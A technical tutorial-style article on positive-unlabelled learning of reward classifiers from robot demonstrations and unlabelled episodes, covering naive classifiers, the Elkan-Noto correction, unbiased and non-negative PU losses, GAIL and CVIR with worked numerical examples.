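# Positive-unlabelled learning of reward classifiers from successful demonstrations

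## Success classifiers, demonstrations and unlabelled episodes

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier on examples of which some are labelled positive and the rest are unlabelled. In robotics, the positive examples are recorded attempts at a task that are known to have succeeded. The unlabelled examples are recorded attempts whose outcome nobody wrote down. The classifier estimates how likely a camera image, or a whole attempt, is to show success. These estimates replace a hand-written reward when a robot learns the task from old recordings.

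### Episodes, policies and rewards

An episode is a recording of one attempt at a task. It contains a sequence of observations (camera images, usually with joint positions) and the action the robot took at each one. A policy is the rule, nowadays a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to collect as much reward as possible over an episode, where the reward is a number assigned to each time step. For stacking one block on another, the natural reward is 1 at each step where the block is on top and 0 at all other steps.

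A simulator can compute that number because it stores the position of every block. On a real robot, engineers have to infer from cameras and joint sensors whether the block is in place. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists earlier workarounds: thermal cameras to follow a liquid, motion capture to track objects, and an accelerometer to tell whether a door was open. Each new task needs its own equipment, which a robot outside the laboratory doesn't have. A hand-written program that detects success from images must first find the objects, which requires a perception system. Learning directly from images was attractive because it seemed to make such a system unnecessary.

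People can usually see at a glance whether one block is on top of another, and a reward classifier learns to make that judgement from examples. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of the classifier's success probability as the reward, which often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal. *PAKT* (2026), which studies robot insertion and assembly, trains a separate visual classifier for each of four tasks and gives a reward of 1 when the output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Such classifiers normally need examples of both success and failure, but labelled failures are scarce in most laboratories' recordings.

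### What a robot log holds

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2019) describes such a log at DeepMind. It contains everything a robot arm did, for any purpose, over more than 400 hours. People drove the arm by remote control (teleoperation), often taking over from a policy partway through an episode. At other times, earlier trained policies or scripts drove it, including a script that moved the gripper to random places and opened and closed it at random. Much of the data came from tasks other than the one under study. The part of the log recorded with three coloured rigid objects contains 37,900 episodes and lasts 193 hours. Only about 600 of those episodes are full teleoperated attempts at the two tasks of interest, lifting a green object and stacking it on a red one.

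The 600 demonstrations also have to be checked for success before they can be used for PU learning, because about 15% of the human demonstrations in the log ended in failure. This checking takes somebody's time. Labels are specific to a task. A perfect lift counts as a failure at stacking, so a new task starts with almost no labelled successes. Cabi and colleagues obtained more supervision by having people draw reward curves for 894 lifting episodes and 1,201 stacking episodes, but most of the log remained unannotated.

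*Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) describes a log of 600 teleoperated demonstrations and 3,118 episodes by seven policies on 12 tabletop tasks. An operator judged every policy episode. Of these, 23.2% were clean successes and another 3.4% reached the goal with a poor finish. Success varied widely by task, with no successes in 270 attempts to clip the cable and a 50% success rate in 240 attempts to put eye drops in a basket. Such labelled logs are unusual. Selvaraj and colleagues looked at eight real-world benchmarks and found none that releases its policies' episodes as a labelled collection, and the large public datasets consist mostly of demonstrations.

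In *RoboJev*, a paper on judging robot videos with a vision-language model, Chen (2026) notes that simple cues such as episode length, smoothness of motion or the origin of the data do not easily yield success labels. The robot's own success reports are also unreliable. In the simulated episodes of *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures* (2026), the system flagged 500 transfers and 500 insertions as successes, but 238 of the transfers and 159 of the insertions had failed.

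The best argument for keeping the unlabelled episodes is an experiment in which Cabi and colleagues held the reward model fixed and trained policies only on episodes of the target task. Success on ordinary blocks fell from 80% to 0% for lifting and from 60% to 0% for stacking. Each figure comes from ten starting positions, but drops this large are hard to attribute to chance. The restricted policies also had fewer episodes to learn from, so the experiment does not separate the value of variety from the value of more data.

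An invented log of 1,000 episodes has 40 labelled successes and 960 unlabelled episodes. Whoever trains the classifier doesn't know that 240 of the unlabelled episodes also succeeded, so only 40 of the 280 successes, or one in seven, are labelled. The class prior, written α, is the share of successes among the unlabelled episodes, 240/960 = 0.25. It is easy to confuse with the share over the whole log, 280/1,000 = 0.28. Bekker and Davis (2018) point out in their survey of the field, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, that some methods define the prior over all the data and others over the unlabelled part, and that the formulas change accordingly.

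These proportions are close to those in the literature. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) used 8,000 simulated episodes for each of four manipulation tasks. It describes about a quarter of the episodes as successful, and each success had a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration. But it lists between 161 and 298 demonstrations per task, which at that rate implies that roughly 32% to 60% of the episodes succeeded.

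### Learning a policy from a log

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from recordings. It fits a network to pairs of observations and actions, treating each recorded action as correct, and uses no reward. Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) say in *Critic Regularized Regression* that it easily fails when much of the data shows random or irrelevant behaviour, or when the policy drifts into situations far from those in the data. In the invented log, cloning only the 40 demonstrations ignores 96% of the episodes, while cloning all 1,000 copies 720 failures.

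Offline reinforcement learning uses the same fixed log but with rewards attached, so it can favour the better actions. Many methods fit a critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a on observation s. The training target for Q(s, a) is the reward at that step plus the critic's own (usually discounted) estimate for the policy's next action. If that action isn't in the log, the critic has no data on it and may rate it far too highly, and the error then enters the targets for earlier steps. Further trials on a robot would expose the mistake, but offline training has only the fixed log.

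Critic-regularised regression (CRR), the method of Wang and colleagues, deals with this by keeping the policy close to recorded actions. It is behaviour cloning with a filter. For each recorded pair (s, a), CRR compares the critic's value for the recorded action with its value for the action that the current policy π would take, and copies the recorded action only if that one scores higher. In its basic form, training maximises the average over the log of

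1[Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s))] · log π(a | s)

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Setting that term to 1 everywhere gives back behaviour cloning. A softer version weights each action by an exponential of its estimated advantage over the policy's own. Because the filter acts on single actions, a failed episode can still be useful: a clean grasp may pass even if the robot dropped the block a second later.

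Adversarial imitation learns a reward and a policy together. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced its standard form, GAIL, in which a discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's observations and actions from those in the demonstrations. The policy gets more reward when the discriminator rates its behaviour as more like a demonstration. The two train in alternation, ideally until the discriminator does no better than chance. The discriminator is in effect a reward classifier, which is why PU learning could enter robotics through it. But each round needs new episodes from the current policy, and Ho and Ermon needed about as many as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. Collecting that many is practical in a simulator but difficult on a physical arm.

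### The three-step procedure

Żołna and colleagues, and later Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, do not need new trials.

1. Train a reward classifier on the demonstrations and the unlabelled episodes.
2. Run the classifier over every frame of every episode, demonstrations included, and store each score as that frame's reward.
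3. Train a policy on the scored log with offline reinforcement learning, as if the scores were true rewards. Both teams used CRR.

Episodes in the log of Cabi and colleagues are usually 200 frames long. At that length, the second step would add 200,000 rewards to the hypothetical log without anyone watching a video. A new task needs new demonstrations and a new classifier, which then rescores the old episodes.

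The classifier scores some of the episodes it was trained on, so it may memorise their labels. A network that gives 1 to every demonstration frame and 0 to everything else fits the training labels perfectly but adds no information beyond them. Żołna and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on half of the unlabelled episodes and the policy on all of them. The classifier also scores single frames, whereas a success label means only that the goal was reached at some point in the episode.

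PU learning concerns the first step. Counting all 960 unlabelled episodes as failures would mislabel the 240 successes among them. The PU loss avoids this by estimating the classifier's error on failures from the demonstrations and the unlabelled episodes together, given an assumed value η for the share of successes.

### Where the method comes from

The statistical problem is older than its use in robotics. Ecologists often have records of where people saw a species but none of where it was absent. In text classification, someone may want a program to find machine-learning papers in a pile of journals, with only their own collection of such papers as labelled examples. According to Bekker and Davis, the term PU learning began to appear in the early 2000s. Xu and Denil (2019) applied the idea to adversarial imitation in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*. They observed that a policy begins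 to succeed during training, so its episodes become a mixture of successes and failures, and a discriminator that must still separate all of them from the demonstrations may rely on irrelevant features. They therefore treated the policy's episodes as unlabelled. A year later, Żołna and colleagues applied the idea to fixed logs, where it beat behaviour cloning on all four manipulation tasks. Both papers cite Elkan and Noto's 2008 *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They are also closely related, since Denil is an author of both and both ran their manipulation experiments on a simulated Kinova Jaco arm.

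### Three difficulties

The PU loss requires the share of successes among the unlabelled episodes, which nobody recorded. In the invented log, someone training the classifier can count the 40 labelled successes and the 960 unlabelled episodes, but not the 240 successes among the unlabelled ones. Xu and Denil chose η by hand, as did Żołna and colleagues. In the log of Selvaraj and colleagues, success rates ranged from zero to one half across tasks that the same seven policies attempted, which suggests how far off a guess could be.

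Most PU methods assume that the labelled successes are a random sample of all successes, which Bekker and Davis call "selected completely at random". Demonstrations seldom meet this assumption. A person at a remote control moves differently from a policy, perhaps on another day and in other light, and a classifier can use these differences to separate the 40 demonstrations from the 960 unlabelled episodes without using any information about the block. Ecologists have long had the same problem, because people record species in the places they visit, so a map of sightings partly reflects where people can go (Warton, Renner and Ramp, 2013, *Model-Based Control of Observer Bias for the Analysis of Presence-Only Data*). In the robot log of Selvaraj and colleagues, two camera faults affected six of the seven policies, and they warn that the images alone may reveal which policy was running.

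The classifier's errors also affect the policy, because in the third step its scores are the only evidence of what the task is. If a frame's score is wrongly high, the critic overvalues the actions that led to it, and CRR then copies them. A wrongly low score can keep the policy from learning from a real success. Cabi and colleagues saw wrongly high scores in their early rounds, when policies exploited "delusions", their term for high rewards for unwanted behaviour. They repaired the reward model by annotating those episodes and retraining, typically two or three times per task. This fix requires running the flawed policy on the robot while a person watches, so it can't be used by someone who has only the log.

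## What goes wrong when unlabelled episodes are treated as failures

The simplest reward classifier, called the naive classifier, is a network trained with every demonstration frame labelled 1 and every unlabelled frame labelled 0. Using it doesn't require believing that every unlabelled episode failed. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) counts this kind of training among the state-of-the-art techniques of PU learning, and Elkan and Noto built their method on it. A one-line formula corrects the classifier's scores when data is unlimited, but they are harder to correct with the amount of data in a robot log.

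### The ideal naive classifier

Żołna and colleagues write the naive loss as the sum of two averages. If D(s) is the score for frame s, between 0 and 1, training minimises

(average of −log D(s) over demonstration frames) + (average of −log(1 − D(s)) over unlabelled frames)

Each term is an average over its own set, so the demonstrations and the unlabelled episodes have equal weight, even though the invented log has 24 unlabelled episodes for every demonstration.

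Let p_P(s) be how often frame s occurs in successful episodes, p_N(s) how often it occurs in failed ones, and p_U(s) how often it occurs in the unlabelled data. A share α of the unlabelled episodes are successes, so (with episodes of equal length)

p_U(s) = αp_P(s) + (1 − α)p_N(s)

Suppose that the demonstrations also follow p_P, that data are unlimited, and that the network can give each frame any score. The loss then splits into a separate problem for each frame: choose D to minimise −p_P log D − p_U log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives p_P/D = p_U/(1 − D), and therefore

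D(s) = p_P(s) / (p_P(s) + p_U(s))

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the same optimum for the GAIL discriminator, with the policy's own behaviour in place of the unlabelled data.

For a frame that never occurs in failures, p_U is αp_P, and the score is 1/(1 + α). No frame can score higher, because occurring in failures only enlarges the denominator. In the invented log, where α = 0.25, the maximum is 0.8, because the demonstrations pull such a frame's score towards 1 with weight 1 while the unlabelled successes pull it towards 0 with weight 0.25. The maximum is close to 1 when successes are rare in the unlabelled data and falls to 0.5 when every unlabelled episode succeeded.

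A reward classifier should estimate the probability that an unlabelled frame s comes from a successful episode, q = P(success | s) = αp_P(s)/p_U(s). The ideal naive score is q/(q + α), which increases with q. The naive classifier therefore ranks frames correctly, although its scores are not the probabilities themselves.

### A world with three states

Suppose every frame shows one of three states, A, B or C. Successful episodes spend 60% of their time in A and 40% in B. Failed episodes spend half their time in B and half in C. As before, α is 0.25.

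| State | p_P | p_N | p_U | Naive score D | P(success \| s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are in the right order, but A's is too low and B's is more than twice the true probability. The classifier overestimates B, despite being trained on false failures, because the demonstrations make up only 4% of the log but half of the loss. A naive score of 0.5 corresponds to a success probability of exactly α, so a cut-off of 0.5 accepts frames with a 25% chance of success. A cut-off of 0.85, which *PAKT* applied to its own classifiers, would never give a reward here because scores cannot exceed 0.8.

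Solving D = q/(q + α) for q gives the correction:

P(success | s) = αD(s) / (1 − D(s))

For A this is 0.25 × 0.8/0.2 = 1. For B it is 0.25 × 0.457/0.543 = 0.21, and for C it is 0.

Elkan and Noto derived this formula in a slightly different form, for a classifier g trained on data in their natural proportions. Their version is (1 − c)/c × g/(1 − g), where c is the probability that a success is labelled. In the invented log, c is 1/7, and an ideal score g never exceeds c. State B gets g = 0.034, so the formula again gives 6 × 0.034/0.966 = 0.21. Elkan and Noto also tested the correction on simulated data, with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points in the plane and a fifth of the positives labelled. They estimated c as 0.193, and the corrected boundary between the classes was close to the one learned from full labels wherever both kinds of point were common.

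Someone who only wants to pick out the most promising frames can skip the correction, because it doesn't change their order. It matters for rewards, because reinforcement learning adds them up. The naive scores total 0.91 for two steps in B and 0.80 for one step in A and one in C. The corrected scores reverse the ranking, with totals of 0.42 and 1. Applying the correction requires a value for α, which isn't in the log.

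### The random-labelling assumption

The derivation assumed that the demonstrations and the successes hidden in the unlabelled data both follow the distribution p_P. This is the random-labelling assumption, which Elkan and Noto state as the condition that every success has the same chance c of being labelled, whatever it looks like. They add that the true classifier can't be learned without some assumption about which successes get labels.

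The classifier can rank A and B wrongly if the demonstrator works differently from the policies in the log. Suppose the demonstrator spends only 20% of the time in A and 80% in B, while the unlabelled episodes stay the same. The ideal naive score is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.15) = 0.57 for A and 0.8/(0.8 + 0.475) = 0.63 for B. The classifier prefers B, although A still guarantees success and B still has a 21% chance. Unlimited data doesn't fix this, and neither does the correction, which gives 0.33 for A and 0.42 for B.

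*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes two existing approaches to biased labelling. Some methods estimate each positive example's chance of being labelled, and others place restrictions on the labelling process that the paper describes as too tight. The first approach would be hard to apply to a robot log in which a person made all the demonstrations and policies produced nearly everything else, because successes like the policies' might have no chance of being labelled.

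Żołna and colleagues chose demonstrations at random in their simulated tasks, so the assumption held by construction. If naive training did harm there, unrepresentative demonstrations were not the cause, except through chance variation in the sampling. In Xu and Denil's experiments, by contrast, a separately trained expert policy produced the demonstrations, and nothing ensured that they resembled the learner's own successes.

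### Memorising the labels

Żołna and colleagues also say that the naive loss reaches its minimum when the classifier reproduces its training labels of 1 and 0. This holds for a finite set of camera images, in which practically no image occurs twice. The ceiling of 0.8 is also correct, but it applies to the underlying distributions, in which successful frames occur in both the positive and the unlabelled data. Papers on the subject often conflate the two results.

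In the three-state world, A appears in both the demonstrations and the unlabelled frames, so a network must give it the same score in both. With real images, each training frame belongs to only one set, so applying the formula for D to the training set gives 1/(1 + 0) = 1 for a demonstration frame and 0/(0 + 1) = 0 for an unlabelled frame. Memorising every label in this way brings the loss to 0, compared with 0.98 for the ideal scores in the example and 1.39 for a constant score of 0.5. A flexible network that trains for long enough can therefore lose the correct ranking and give a reward of 1 to every frame of a demonstration and 0 to every frame of an unlabelled episode.

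*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) attributes the bias to counting unlabelled samples as negatives. With unlimited data and random labelling, that bias amounts only to the curve q/(q + α), which the correction removes. The paper's remedy makes more sense as a defence against memorisation than as a correction for this bias. It first trains a PU classifier to find episodes that score low throughout, then trains the final classifier using only those episodes as failures.

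Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, point out that large networks can fit clean labels almost perfectly and still do well on new data. In the invented log, however, many labels are wrong: 240 successes are labelled 0, six for every demonstration. A network that fits all of these labels has learned to separate those successes from the demonstrations by something unrelated to success.

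Garg and colleagues saw this on image data. Early in naive training, the unlabelled positives scored much higher than the negatives, but the two groups became harder to separate as training continued. In one test, the network had to distinguish the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from the other five, and half of the unlabelled images were positive. Naive training reached 76.9% accuracy, but only because the researchers used fully labelled data to choose when to stop, which is impossible with an unlabelled robot log. The usual substitute, stopping when the loss on held-out positive and unlabelled data no longer falls, ended training much too early.

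They then gave the same network the true α and, on each pass through the data, removed that share of the unlabelled images from the negatives, starting with the highest-scoring. Accuracy rose to 82.3% without early stopping. This is good evidence that the false negatives caused much of the lost accuracy, since the change acts directly on them. The images were photographs of objects, though, and labelling was random.

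Using a smaller network to prevent memorisation can also break the ranking. Garg and colleagues give another example, in which the positives fill one triangle in the plane and the negatives fill another below it, so a horizontal line separates them perfectly. A linear classifier trained to separate positives from an equal mixture of positives and negatives learns a tilted line, however many training points there are, and so ranks some points wrongly. Correct ranking is guaranteed only if the classifier is flexible enough to represent the ideal naive scores, and such a classifier may also be flexible enough to memorise.

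A classifier may have very few demonstrations to memorise. In Żołna and colleagues' second group of tasks, a set of nine simulated control problems, eight tasks had 30 demonstrations or fewer, and one of these, a swimming fish, had a single demonstration in 200 episodes. The ninth, a humanoid runner, had 53. Żołna and colleagues describe flat labels as equivalent to a fully overfitted reward model, and policies trained on flat labels did markedly worse than policies trained with a regularised naive classifier.

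### The same labels in adversarial imitation

GAIL trains its discriminator with the naive loss, but uses the policy's latest attempts in place of the unlabelled log. Xu and Denil argue that this makes the same mistake, because the policy's successful attempts are also labelled 0. This does little harm early in training, when the policy nearly always fails and whatever separates its attempts from the demonstrations is likely to matter for the task. Once many attempts succeed, the discriminator can only keep separating the two sources by using irrelevant features. If each attempt were marked as a success or a failure, the successful ones could be used as extra demonstrations. Xu and Denil use PU learning as a substitute for these marks.

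In this version of GAIL, the policy's reward is −log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D gives an ideal reward of log((1 + α)/α) for a frame that only successes contain, where α is now the policy's current success rate. This reward is 4.6 when 1% of attempts succeed, 1.6 at 25% and 0.69 at 100%, so the policy is rewarded less for the same good frame as it gets better at reaching it. The corrected score αD/(1 − D) would stay at 1 throughout.

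A falling reward does not by itself make the discriminator use irrelevant features. If the policy's successes looked exactly like the demonstrations and data were unlimited, their scores would fall towards 0.5, but successes would still rank above failures. The discriminator learns irrelevant features only if it can memorise a finite set of demonstrations (Xu and Denil had 50 for lifting and 200 for stacking) or if the demonstrator and the policy differ in some lasting way. Camera images can easily contain both details to memorise and lasting differences.

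A defender of GAIL can reply that its labels are correct, because 0 means "produced by the policy", which is true of every attempt, successful or not. Ho and Ermon set out to make the policy visit states and choose actions as often as the demonstrator does. When the match is perfect, the discriminator D is 1/2 everywhere and carries no information, which is the intended result because there is nothing left to correct. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* states that GAIL is an imitation method and does not recover a reward.

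The two positions lead to different behaviour. Suppose a policy in the three-state world learns to spend all its time in A and always succeeds. The discriminator gives A a score of 0.6/(0.6 + 1) = 0.375 and B a score of 1, which pushes the policy towards B until it spends 40% of its time there. This change is correct if the aim is to copy the demonstrator, but pointless if the aim is to stack the block. Xu and Denil say they have the second aim, since in most imitation problems people care more about getting the task done than about how closely the robot copies them. Their proposal is therefore better understood as changing the objective than as fixing a faulty one.

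However, the reply depends on the policy matching the demonstrations exactly. Ho and Ermon concede that exact matching is of no practical use with finite demonstrations, because it would bar the policy from every state and action missing from the few recorded episodes. They rely instead on a discriminator network that generalises between similar states. A discriminator that memorises the demonstrations will keep separating them from the policy's attempts however good the policy becomes. It can also separate them by features the policy cannot change, such as the lighting in the recordings. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the PU version's assumed share η should rise as the policy improves, but they kept it fixed. On the manipulation tasks, their PU policies eventually got worse too.

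The defence does not apply to a fixed log. The recorded episodes do not change in response to the classifier, so they cannot move closer to the demonstrations, and training does not push the scores towards 1/2. The classifier's only purpose is to supply rewards for a task, and for that purpose the 240 hidden successes have the wrong label.

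## A loss that does not need labelled failures

Nobody knows which episodes are the 240 hidden successes, so they can't be relabelled individually, but their combined effect on the loss can be estimated. Averaging over the demonstrations gives the loss a success adds when it is counted as a failure, and the class prior gives the share of successes. The PU loss subtracts the product of these two numbers.

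### Subtracting the hidden successes

Let g(s) be the network's raw output for frame s, which can be any number, and let D(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(s))) be the score between 0 and 1. Write ℓ⁺ for the loss on a frame whose correct label is success, and ℓ⁻ for the loss on a frame whose correct label is failure. With full labels, training would minimise the ordinary risk

R = αE_P[ℓ⁺] + (1 − α)E_N[ℓ⁻]

where E_P and E_N are averages over frames of successful and failed episodes. The second average needs labelled failures. But the unlabelled data are a mixture, p_U = αp_P + (1 − α)p_N, so

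(1 − α)p_N = p_U − αp_P

Averaging ℓ⁻ over both sides gives

(1 − α)E_N[ℓ⁻] = E_U[ℓ⁻] − αE_P[ℓ⁻]

The right-hand side contains no failures. Putting it into the ordinary risk, and writing η for the value that somebody has to assume for α, gives the PU loss:

ηR⁺(P) − ηR⁻(P) + R⁻(U)

Here R⁺(P) is the average loss on the demonstrations when they count as successes, R⁻(P) is their average loss when they count as failures, and R⁻(U) is the average loss on the unlabelled frames when they all count as failures. The first term penalises low scores on demonstrations. The last term, like the naive loss, penalises high scores on all unlabelled frames, including the successes among them. The middle term subtracts an estimate of the penalty on those successes, so the last two terms together estimate the loss on failures. Below, "failure term" means this pair.

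In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017), Kiryo, Niu and colleagues trace this formula to work by du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama in 2014 and 2015. The formula is called unbiased because its average over repeated samples equals the ordinary risk, provided that the classifier is fixed in advance, η = α, and successes are labelled at random. The labelling must be random because the demonstrations stand in for the hidden successes. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still uses the same substitution, for image generators.

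### The ideal output

With the logistic loss, ℓ⁺ is log(1 + e^(−g)) and ℓ⁻ is log(1 + e^g). These equal −log D and −log(1 − D), the two penalties in the naive loss. Since ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻ = −g, the PU loss shortens to

E_U[log(1 + e^g)] − ηE_P[g]

For a single frame, training minimises p_U log(1 + e^g) − ηp_P g. The derivative with respect to g is p_U D − ηp_P, which is zero when

D(s) = ηp_P(s)/p_U(s)

If η equals α, this is the probability that the frame comes from a successful episode. In the three-state world with η = 0.25, state A gets 0.25 × 0.60/0.150 = 1, B gets 0.25 × 0.40/0.475 = 0.21, and C gets 0.

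The corrected naive scores were also 1, 0.21 and 0. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the PU loss therefore offers nothing beyond the naive classifier with its one-line correction, so any advantage it has must come from how it behaves on limited data. Both methods need α, but the naive classifier needs it only after training.

The choice of ℓ matters for rewards. Kiryo and colleagues trained with the sigmoid loss, which is 1 − D for a success and D for a failure. This loss is linear in D, so the best score is 1 for any frame that is more likely than not to come from a success and 0 for any other. That is fine for sorting images into two classes, but as a reward it would give state B, which has a 21% chance of coming from a success, the same score as a state with no chance.

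### How the failure term goes below zero

The estimated loss on failures can be negative, although the true loss cannot, because the estimate is the difference between averages over two separate samples. Suppose the demonstrations in the three-state world happen to spend 65% of their time in A instead of 60%. The ratio for A becomes 0.25 × 0.65/0.150 = 1.08, and no score can be that high. The logistic PU loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as g rises for A, by 0.0125 for each further unit. This happens even without a neural network, when there are only three scores to fit.

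Wilton, Koay and colleagues (2022) found the same thing for decision trees in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning using Random Forests via Recursive Greedy Risk Minimization*. A decision tree sorts examples into groups and gives each group one score. The best score for a group is η times its share of the positives, divided by its share of the unlabelled examples. If the best score exceeds 1, the logistic PU loss has no lower bound. For example, a group with 10 of the 40 demonstrations and 40 of the 960 unlabelled episodes would have a best score of 1.5.

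Setting η too high causes the same problem even with unlimited data. For a frame that appears only in successes, p_U = αp_P and the ratio is η/α, so the logistic version has no minimum whenever η exceeds α.

The problem is much worse with camera images, because a flexible network can memorise them and raise the scores of the demonstration frames without raising any others. If the network gives 0.99 to every demonstration frame and 0.01 to every unlabelled frame, the failure term is 0.01 − 0.25 × 4.61 = −1.14. At 0.9999 and 0.0001 it is −2.30. The ideal scores in the three-state world have a higher total loss, 0.24, so training would move away from them towards memorised labels. Unlike the naive loss, which stops at 0, the PU loss keeps falling as the memorised scores become more extreme.

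Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by training networks to separate even digits from odd ones. Even digits were the positive class and made up about half of the images. The PU network had 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images, while an ordinary network for comparison had 100 labelled even digits and 50 labelled odd ones. Each network had a single hidden layer of 100 units, and so about 500 times as many weights as the comparison network had images. The PU loss on the training data kept falling and became negative. On test images, the PU network at first had a lower loss than the comparison network, but its loss then rose and finished higher. The experiment used the sigmoid loss, which prevents the PU loss from going below −η, whereas the logistic loss sets no such limit.

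### The non-negative loss

The repair proposed by Kiryo and colleagues is to stop the failure term at zero:

ηR⁺(P) + max(0, R⁻(U) − ηR⁻(P))

Their training procedure works on mini-batches, small random portions of the data that each contain some demonstrations and some unlabelled examples.

1. Compute r = R⁻(U) − ηR⁻(P) on the mini-batch.
2. If r is at least −β, where β is a small tolerance, take an ordinary step that lowers the whole unbiased loss.
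3. If r is below −β, leave out the success term and take a step that raises r. Multiply the size of this step by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

The third step lowers the scores of the demonstrations in the mini-batch and raises those of the unlabelled examples, which partly undoes the memorising. Kiryo and colleagues used β = 0 and γ = 1 in all their benchmark experiments.

This correction is easy to lose when copying the method, because it doesn't follow from the formula. Where the maximum is 0, the gradient contains only the success term, which pushes the demonstration scores higher still. The ideal scores also don't minimise the clipped loss. The network with scores of 0.99 and 0.01 has a clipped loss of 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025, far below 0.24. Letting software differentiate the clipped loss is therefore a different method from the one that Kiryo and colleagues tested. *A Unified and Stable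 Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) mentions another option, which is to replace the maximum with an absolute value. When r is negative, the gradient of |r| points the same way as the corrective step, so ordinary training includes the correction.

On MNIST, the non-negative version's loss levelled off during training instead of falling sharply, and its final test loss was the lowest of the three. Clipping made no difference with a linear classifier. Kiryo and colleagues then trained deeper networks on four datasets with 1,000 positives each, and repeated everything with ten random samples. The networks overfitted on all four datasets with the unbiased loss, but on none with the non-negative loss.

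For a classifier chosen in advance, a negative estimate is often unlikely. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, the true failure term is 0.1, and there are 40 demonstrations and 960 unlabelled examples. A bound derived by Kiryo and colleagues then puts the chance of a negative estimate below 1 in 2,000. If the true term is 0.05, the bound rises to 15%. A better classifier has a smaller failure term, so its estimate can more easily turn negative. Training makes the problem worse than these figures suggest, because it searches for the classifier with the lowest estimate.

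The limit's effect is easy to see with the sigmoid loss, where r is the average score of the unlabelled frames minus η times the average score of the demonstrations. If the demonstrations score close to 1, the unlabelled frames must average at least η to keep r above zero, so the network can no longer give all of them 0. In the invented log, it could meet the limit by giving 1 to any 240 of the 960 unlabelled episodes. Xu and Denil describe the PU objective as encouraging some proportion of positives, while the network's inductive bias (its built-in preference for some patterns over others) determines which examples those are. The method works if the easiest pattern to extend from the demonstrations is a block on top of another block, but the network could satisfy the same loss by learning the lighting on the day of recording.

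### The versions in the robotics papers

Xu and Denil used the non-negative loss in its logistic form. They set β to 0 for every task in adversarial imitation. They also used a PU classifier to detect frames where a separately learned reward was unreliable. With that classifier, they set β to 0.7 for stacking, which lets the failure term fall to −0.7 before the correction begins.

It is safer to implement their method from the conference version or from Kiryo and colleagues, because the preprint has two apparent misprints. Its logistic form of the loss swaps the demonstrations and the policy's episodes inside the maximum, and its algorithm gives the same gradient whether or not a mini-batch violates the limit. Followed literally, the algorithm would apply the corrective step every time and never train on the success term. The conference version has different gradients for the two cases, which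 match the procedure of Kiryo and colleagues.

Żołna and colleagues give the loss without clipping in both their derivation and their algorithm, with logistic penalties and η = 0.5 throughout. If a quarter of their unlabelled episodes succeeded, as their description suggests, the ratio for a frame found only in successes is 2, and the loss as printed has no minimum. Their reward models still worked well enough to train good policies. Random changes to the training images may have made memorising hard enough to prevent this problem, training may have ended before the scores became extreme, or the code may have clipped the loss even though the paper doesn't mention it. It is unclear from the paper which of these explains the result, so it supports PU learning with those safeguards but is weak evidence that clipping is unnecessary. A later paper on offline policy learning, *Reachability Weighted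 Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025), gives the non-negative form of the loss.

### Discarding the likely successes

Garg and colleagues avoid the subtraction altogether. Their procedure of dropping the highest-scoring share α of the unlabelled examples before each pass minimises a loss that they call the conditional value ignoring risk (CVIR):

αR⁺(P) + (1 − α)R⁻(unlabelled examples that remain)

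Neither term can be negative, so the loss cannot decrease without limit. If the classifier already gives a high score to a success hidden in the unlabelled data, that example no longer counts as a failure, and memorising it as a failure does not reduce the loss.

Garg and colleagues compared the losses on images and film reviews, and gave each method the true α. The figures are accuracies in per cent. For the two methods with an asterisk, they used full labels to find the best moment to stop training.

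| Task and network | CVIR | Non-negative PU | Unbiased PU* | Naive* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 in two halves, ResNet | 82.3 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-10 in two halves, convolutional | 78.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10 in two halves, fully connected | 66.9 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| Dogs and cats, ResNet | 73.3 | 71.8 | 68.8 | 67.3 |
| Dogs and cats, convolutional | 71.7 | 67.9 | 67.5 | 70.5 |
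| Digits 0–4 and 5–9, fully connected | 96.3 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 94.2 |
| Digits 1 and 7, fully connected | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 96.9 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 87.4 | 86.2 | 85.9 | 86.1 |

CVIR came first in every row. The non-negative loss beat naive training in six of the eight rows and did clearly worse in the other two, which used a convolutional network. Even allowing for the help that naive training got from full labels, the non-negative loss improves on it less decisively than the theory might suggest. Most of its practical value may be that it removes the need to guess when to stop training.

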